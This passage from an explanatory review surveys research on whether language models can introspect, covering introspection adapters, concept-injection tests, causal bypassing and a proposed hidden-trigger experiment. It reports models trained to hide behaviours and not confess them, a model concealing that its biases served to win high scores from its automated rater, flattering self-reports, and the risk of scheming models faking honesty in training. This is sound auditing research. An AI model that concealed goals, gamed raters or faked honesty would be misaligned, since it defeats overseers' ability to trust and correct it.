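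The team also acknowledged that choosing between goods and services is an artificial test, and far from the most important kind of decision that people might want a model to explain. The training carried over to new agents and new products, but every test involved multi-attribute choice. Nobody tested whether it would help a model explain a different kind of process. The team planned to train models on a wider range of self-reports and to study decisions that matter more for safety.

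### Training models to report their behaviour

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to report on themselves for a more practical purpose, to find out what unwanted behaviour a model has learned. The work was part of a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic. They made hundreds of copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and fine-tuned each to behave in a particular way. One copy brought up tidal pools in every conversation, another played down fire risks, and another always bought the cheapest home.

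They then used correct descriptions of what each copy had learned to train an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that can be attached to any of the copies. With the adapter attached, a copy would describe what it had learned when the researchers asked about its behaviour. Because one adapter had to work for every copy, it could not succeed by always producing the same description.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to confess to them. An AI investigator identified the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% of the time with the next-best tool. In another test, a model admitted to 16 of the 52 biases it had learned with the adapter, but only 2 without it. The model never disclosed the aim that all 52 biases served, which was to get high scores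 from the automated system that rated its answers.

As in Plunkett's third experiment, the researchers tested whether training on implanted behaviours would help a model report something that was already there. They used two behaviours that models had never admitted under direct questioning. The model described these behaviours in 22% and 26% of its answers when they were added after the adapter was trained, but in only 8% and 10% when they had been present from the start. The training therefore carried over to existing behaviours, but much less strongly than the correlations in Plunkett's experiment might suggest.

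The adapter also produces many false reports. When the researchers attached it to a model without any implanted behaviour, the model often reported having behaviours from the adapter's training examples, so an auditor would have to check each report before relying on it. Shenoy and colleagues cite Plunkett's paper as some evidence for introspection, but leave open whether their own method produces introspection in the strict sense.

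In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe their internal features and the causes of their outputs. Models explained their own workings better than other models could. Singh and colleagues think this advantage follows from how the models are built, because a model already works with its own internal representations, while a different model must first learn to interpret them.

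### Testing reports without special training

Most people who ask a model to explain itself have not trained it to report on itself. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, ran a test similar to Plunkett's on four families of models without fine-tuning them first. The models chose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software, each with four attributes that could be low, medium or high, and also said which attribute had mattered most.

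Freedman and Toni fitted weights to each model's choices on 400 problems, then used them to predict its choices on 100 new ones. The predictions were right 80.4% of the time, but the attribute the model named matched the one with the most influence in the fitted weights only 61% of the time. Some mismatches may be due to errors in the fitted weights. But Freedman and Toni also asked the same models, in a fresh conversation, to score how decisive each attribute was without making a choice, and the top-scored attribute matched equally often. Making the choice did not seem to give the models any extra information about what had influenced it.

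In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) raise a more serious doubt about what models know about themselves. They measured how often models behaved in certain ways, such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushed back, then asked the models to predict these rates for different situations. They used nine sets of behavioural tests on models from six companies and laboratories.

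When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. When Blandfort and Pawar showed the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, the correlation was 0.28. The average of other models' predictions about themselves matched a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answers more flattering. Leading commercial models were not detectably better at describing themselves than smaller ones, though the data could not rule out a small improvement.

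These results do not overturn Plunkett's main finding, because a model could not use a general theory of AI behaviour to work out that Macbeth likes high ceilings and noise. The tasks also differ, since a model applies its attribute weights each time it chooses, while the rate at which it gives in to users exists only across many conversations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that, during any one answer, a model may contain nothing from which it could determine that rate.

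They also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models improved at the kind of prediction they had practised, but the improvement did not carry over broadly to other behaviours or kinds of question. The fine-tuning also changed the models' behaviour, so some of what they had learned to report was out of date.

Plunkett's third experiment would benefit from Blandfort and Pawar's comparison with other models. Researchers could give a different model the same practice at reporting weights, then ask it how it weighs the attributes of Jean Valjean's cereal. If its answers matched GPT-4o's choices as well as GPT-4o's own reports did, the correlation of 0.71 would show only that the two models have similar ideas about Jean Valjean.

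## How can introspection be told apart from stored self-knowledge?

A model can't guess random attribute weights, but it could report them without observing how it chooses. Training it to favour high ceilings when it plays Macbeth may also have stored the fact that Macbeth favours high ceilings, which the model could recall when asked. Morris and Plunkett's November 2025 forum post, *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explains why most experiments on language models can't distinguish this stored self-knowledge from introspection.

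### Two causal paths

Morris and Plunkett count a report as introspection only if it is true and grounded, meaning that the internal state it describes caused the report. They took the grounding requirement from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic.

Suppose researchers fine-tune a model on examples of risky bets, and it then describes itself as a risk-taker. The description is grounded if the causes run like this:

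training → preference for risk → report

But the training may have had two separate effects:

training → preference for risk

training → stored belief about liking risk → report

The report is accurate either way, but in the second case the preference doesn't cause it. If the preference vanished and the belief stayed, the model would still call itself a risk-taker. Morris and Plunkett named this causal bypassing. Betley's team had already raised the possibility about their own results, and Morris and Plunkett pointed out that it threatens any experiment in which researchers change something inside a model and then ask the model about it. For example, a hint in a prompt might influence a model's answer and also lead the model to mention the hint, without the influence causing the mention.

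Their own 2025 experiment also can't distinguish introspection from stored self-knowledge. The models' reports would match their learned weights if the models accessed those weights while choosing, but also if fine-tuning had stored a description of the weights. The models gave their reports in a fresh context window, so they couldn't look back at their choices, but they could still use what training had stored. The gains from introspection training don't rule out stored self-knowledge either, since practice could make a model better at retrieving stored descriptions.

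To rule out causal bypassing, researchers would have to change an internal state in a way that could plausibly lead to an accurate report only through that state. Morris and Plunkett admit that judging this relies a lot on intuition, because nobody can yet guarantee that changing one thing inside a model changes nothing else. When they wrote the post, they thought only Lindsey's experiment had met this standard.

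### Injecting a concept

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each passing long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. Lindsey found the pattern of activations that goes with a concept by comparing the model's activations on different texts. For "all caps", he recorded the activations on a text in capitals and subtracted the activations on a control text. He then added the resulting pattern, or concept vector, while the model was working on something else:

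altered activations = original activations + strength × concept vector

Lindsey told Anthropic's Claude models that he could inject "thoughts" in this way, and asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, the publicly released models never claimed to detect anything. To check whether the injections just made the models more inclined to say yes, Lindsey also injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The models did not say yes more often.

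Morris and Plunkett were impressed that the model could tell there had been an injection, but not that it could name the concept, since injecting "bread" might simply cause it to talk about bread. A vector for "all caps" has nothing to do with the idea of being injected, so they saw no way for the model to report an injection except through the altered state.

Derek Shiller, a philosopher, replied that a model might claim to detect an injected thought without any awareness of its own state. He imagined a playwright who has bet $1,000 that he can work the word "aardvark" into his play. In the next scene, a neurosurgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks if the patient feels anything. The playwright has the patient say yes, because the patient can then describe seeing an aardvark. Injecting a concept might affect a model as the bet affects the playwright. If the injection inclines the model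 to mention bread, claiming to detect an injected thought gives it a convenient way to do so. Shiller noted that some of Lindsey's earlier research had shown that models can plan ahead in this way.

Morris and Plunkett added a correction to their post, saying that causal bypassing might explain even the detection result. Lindsey then tried a prompt that told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected no injected thought. A model biased toward mentioning bread could now do so without first reporting an injected thought, but Lindsey still found a detection rate of 18% over 50 trials. Shiller called this decent evidence for Lindsey's interpretation, though he still wanted more experiments. A harder test, raised in the same discussion, would be to tell the model that any injected thought will be about one concept and then inject a different one. A model biased toward mentioning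 the second concept should then tend to say that it detects no injected thought.

### What models detect

Later experiments have made Shiller's explanation less likely but also suggest that models detect less than Lindsey's examples might imply. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test on two large open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with 821 concepts. Qwen detected the injection in 4% to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer used, but named the right concept in only 1% to 14%. It named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three-quarters of those guesses were "apple".

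If the models were saying yes in order to talk about the injected concept, they should have gone on to talk about it, not apples. Lederman and Mahowald also tried stopping the injection before the model began its answer. When the injection was in the later layers, Qwen then mentioned the concept much less often but detected the injection about as often as before. They conclude that models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying it, and then make up the content. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account, in which people also fill in plausible explanations.

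Some of the models' yes answers were clearly false. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at a setting where it reported injections in itself distinctly more often than in another model, it said it felt as though it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It claimed to detect its own injections more often than this, so a bias toward answering yes doesn't explain the whole effect, but a single yes from a model under injection is weak evidence that it detected the injection.

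In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism in another open model, Gemma 3. They found that some features in the layers just after the injection respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends on largely separate mechanisms. The ability to detect injections comes from the later training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one.

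The same training seems to suppress the ability. When the researchers removed the part of Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 11% to 64%, while its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7%. The researchers suspect that assistants learn to deny having thoughts, which would make them underreport what they can detect.

But a model may detect a disturbance without recognizing it as a change in its own internal state. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged and used a strange prompt telling the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama often attributed these prompts to an injected thought. When the researchers also offered "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, Llama did little better than chance at telling the two apart. The disturbances may well have caused its reports, which would make them grounded,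 but Llama was reporting that something was odd, not specifically that its activations were.

Injections may also be unusually easy to detect. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed models nine sentences, altered the activations on one and asked which it was. With the most favourable injection, the open model OLMo 3 answered correctly 90% of the time. But a simple statistical classifier reading the model's activations was right 99% of the time, and 37% of the time even when the model's weights were random instead of trained (chance is 11%). An injection leaves such an obvious trace that a model could report it without being able to report how it makes an ordinary decision. Lederman and Mahowald likewise say that models may know their preferences by some other mechanism.

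### Is grounding enough?

Researchers also disagree about whether a causal link matters most. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who wakes up, reads a thermometer that someone used on him while he slept, and correctly says that he has a fever. His temperature caused his report, but he did not introspect, because anybody could have read the thermometer. They propose that a model introspects only if it can learn about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

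They tested this with a model's "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. They asked four models to write a sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always said high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after a "factual" one, whatever the real setting. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

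Morris and Plunkett would reject the thermometer case too, because they don't count inferences from a model's own outputs as introspection. The two standards differ on stored self-knowledge. A model that looked up a stored fact about Macbeth's ceiling preference might well satisfy Song and colleagues, since an outsider would have to collect and analyse dozens of choices to learn the same thing. It would not satisfy Morris and Plunkett, because the stored fact could stay the same even if the preference changed.

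### A hidden trigger

Morris has proposed an experiment that would create such a change. In 2025 he received $15,000 for it from ACX Grants, which, according to *ACX Grants Results 2025*, funded 42 of its 654 applicants. In his proposal on Manifund, he plans to give a model a preference and also a hidden trigger that reverses it, then ask the model about its preference when the trigger is present. If the model normally prefers large condos, the two explanations predict different reports:

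| | What the model chooses | Report from cached self-knowledge | Report from introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the trigger | Large condos | Prefers large condos | Prefers large condos |
| With the trigger | Small condos | Prefers large condos | Prefers small condos |

Morris wrote that correct reports of the reversed preference would be compelling evidence for real-time introspection. That may be too strong. Researchers have to train the trigger into the model, and the same training could also store the fact that the model prefers small condos when the trigger is present. The model could then report the reversal correctly by retrieving that stored fact. A failure would be easier to interpret, because a model that kept reporting a preference for large condos while choosing small ones would plainly not be basing its reports on its choices.

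When he applied for the grant, Morris had one small working prototype of the test. As of November 2026, he does not appear to have published a result from it. He planned to extend the test to many kinds of choices and triggers, then use it to judge methods of training models to introspect. One method was to train models to report other properties of their choices, such as how much they dislike losses or inequality. Another was to give a model problems it could solve in only a few ways, such as mazes, infer from its behaviour which way it had used, and train it to report that. He also considered injecting concepts into a model and training it to report them. He expected the grant to pay for six to eight months of computing.

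### Looking for a shared cause

Plunkett has since studied the problem by looking inside the model, working with David Atkinson and David Bau but not Morris. Atkinson and colleagues repeated the 2025 experiment on Qwen3 models of several sizes, training them only on characters' choices, not on reports. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report the random preferences accurately.

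In a longer analysis, that model learned to act on the preferences well before it could describe them accurately. After 1,000 steps of training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the target weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

Over the same period, the information about preferences seemed to move to earlier layers. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the parts of the model that put things into words can use this information only if it is stored early enough. In support of this, a smaller model reported its preferences more accurately when they trained only its first 10 to 20 layers than when they trained all 40.

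They then looked for a sign of grounding that doesn't require checking whether a report is true. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same examples, but one started from the 1,000-step version, which reported badly, and the other from the 3,000-step version, which reported well. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained adapter contributed to making choices and to reporting preferences. They compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

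The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched off everything except the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other task. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of their behaviour.

This is some of the best evidence so far that reports and choices can have a shared cause. If a model stored its preference separately from an unconnected description of it, the two tasks should have relied on different parts of the model. But the overlap doesn't show that the model observes its decisions as it makes them. It may use the same stored information both to choose and to report. Changing that information would then change both, so the report would be based on the preference but not on the process of choosing.

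The method also can't yet show whether a particular model's report is grounded. The two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that a low score is not strong evidence against a report. They suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one that gives the right answer by an ungrounded route. They studied adapters rather than whole models, and their task involved simple preferences over five attributes.

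Other researchers have found that training a model to report on itself can lead to causal bypassing. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning taught models to report internal signals, such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate when the signal varied naturally but tracked it poorly when the researchers changed it directly, so the models must have been relying on something that usually accompanied the signal. Including direct changes in training fixed most of the problem. Morris's introspection training rewarded accurate reports without any such changes, so it could have encouraged the same shortcut.

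### Why Morris thinks it matters

Morris's interest in introspection is partly practical. In his proposal on Manifund, he argues that if models could accurately describe what drives their behaviour, people could use the descriptions to detect deceptive or power-seeking motives and to decide when to trust a model's answers. Cached self-knowledge could serve some of these purposes, since a model that has stored the fact that it favours risky bets can still report this to users.

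Morris and Plunkett expect a model's stored facts about itself to fail in unfamiliar situations, because training can't provide one for every situation. They say a model that could observe its own decision process could in principle describe it correctly even in a new situation. Developers most need to know what a model is doing in these situations. No one has yet shown that reports based on the actual decision process are more reliable there, and it would be hard to show without first knowing which reports those are.

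Morris and his colleagues also accept that introspection training would not help with a model that is already scheming and knows enough about its situation to fake honesty during training. They hope to use it earlier, alongside other safety training, to make models less likely to become deceptive. But Lindsey warns that a model that is more aware of its own states might be better at deception, and Lederman and Mahowald point out that a model that can detect changes to its activations could learn more about its situation.

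Morris suggests that introspection training may someday help researchers measure and understand sentience in AI. A model's statements about its feelings are currently poor evidence of sentience, because models learn from text in which people describe their inner lives and can imitate those descriptions regardless of what is happening inside them. Grounded reports would at least depend on what is happening inside the model. Whether that amounts to experience depends on the theory of consciousness. On one theory, awareness of one's own mental states may be enough to make them conscious, but Lederman and Mahowald take no position on whether detecting an injection is the right kind of awareness.
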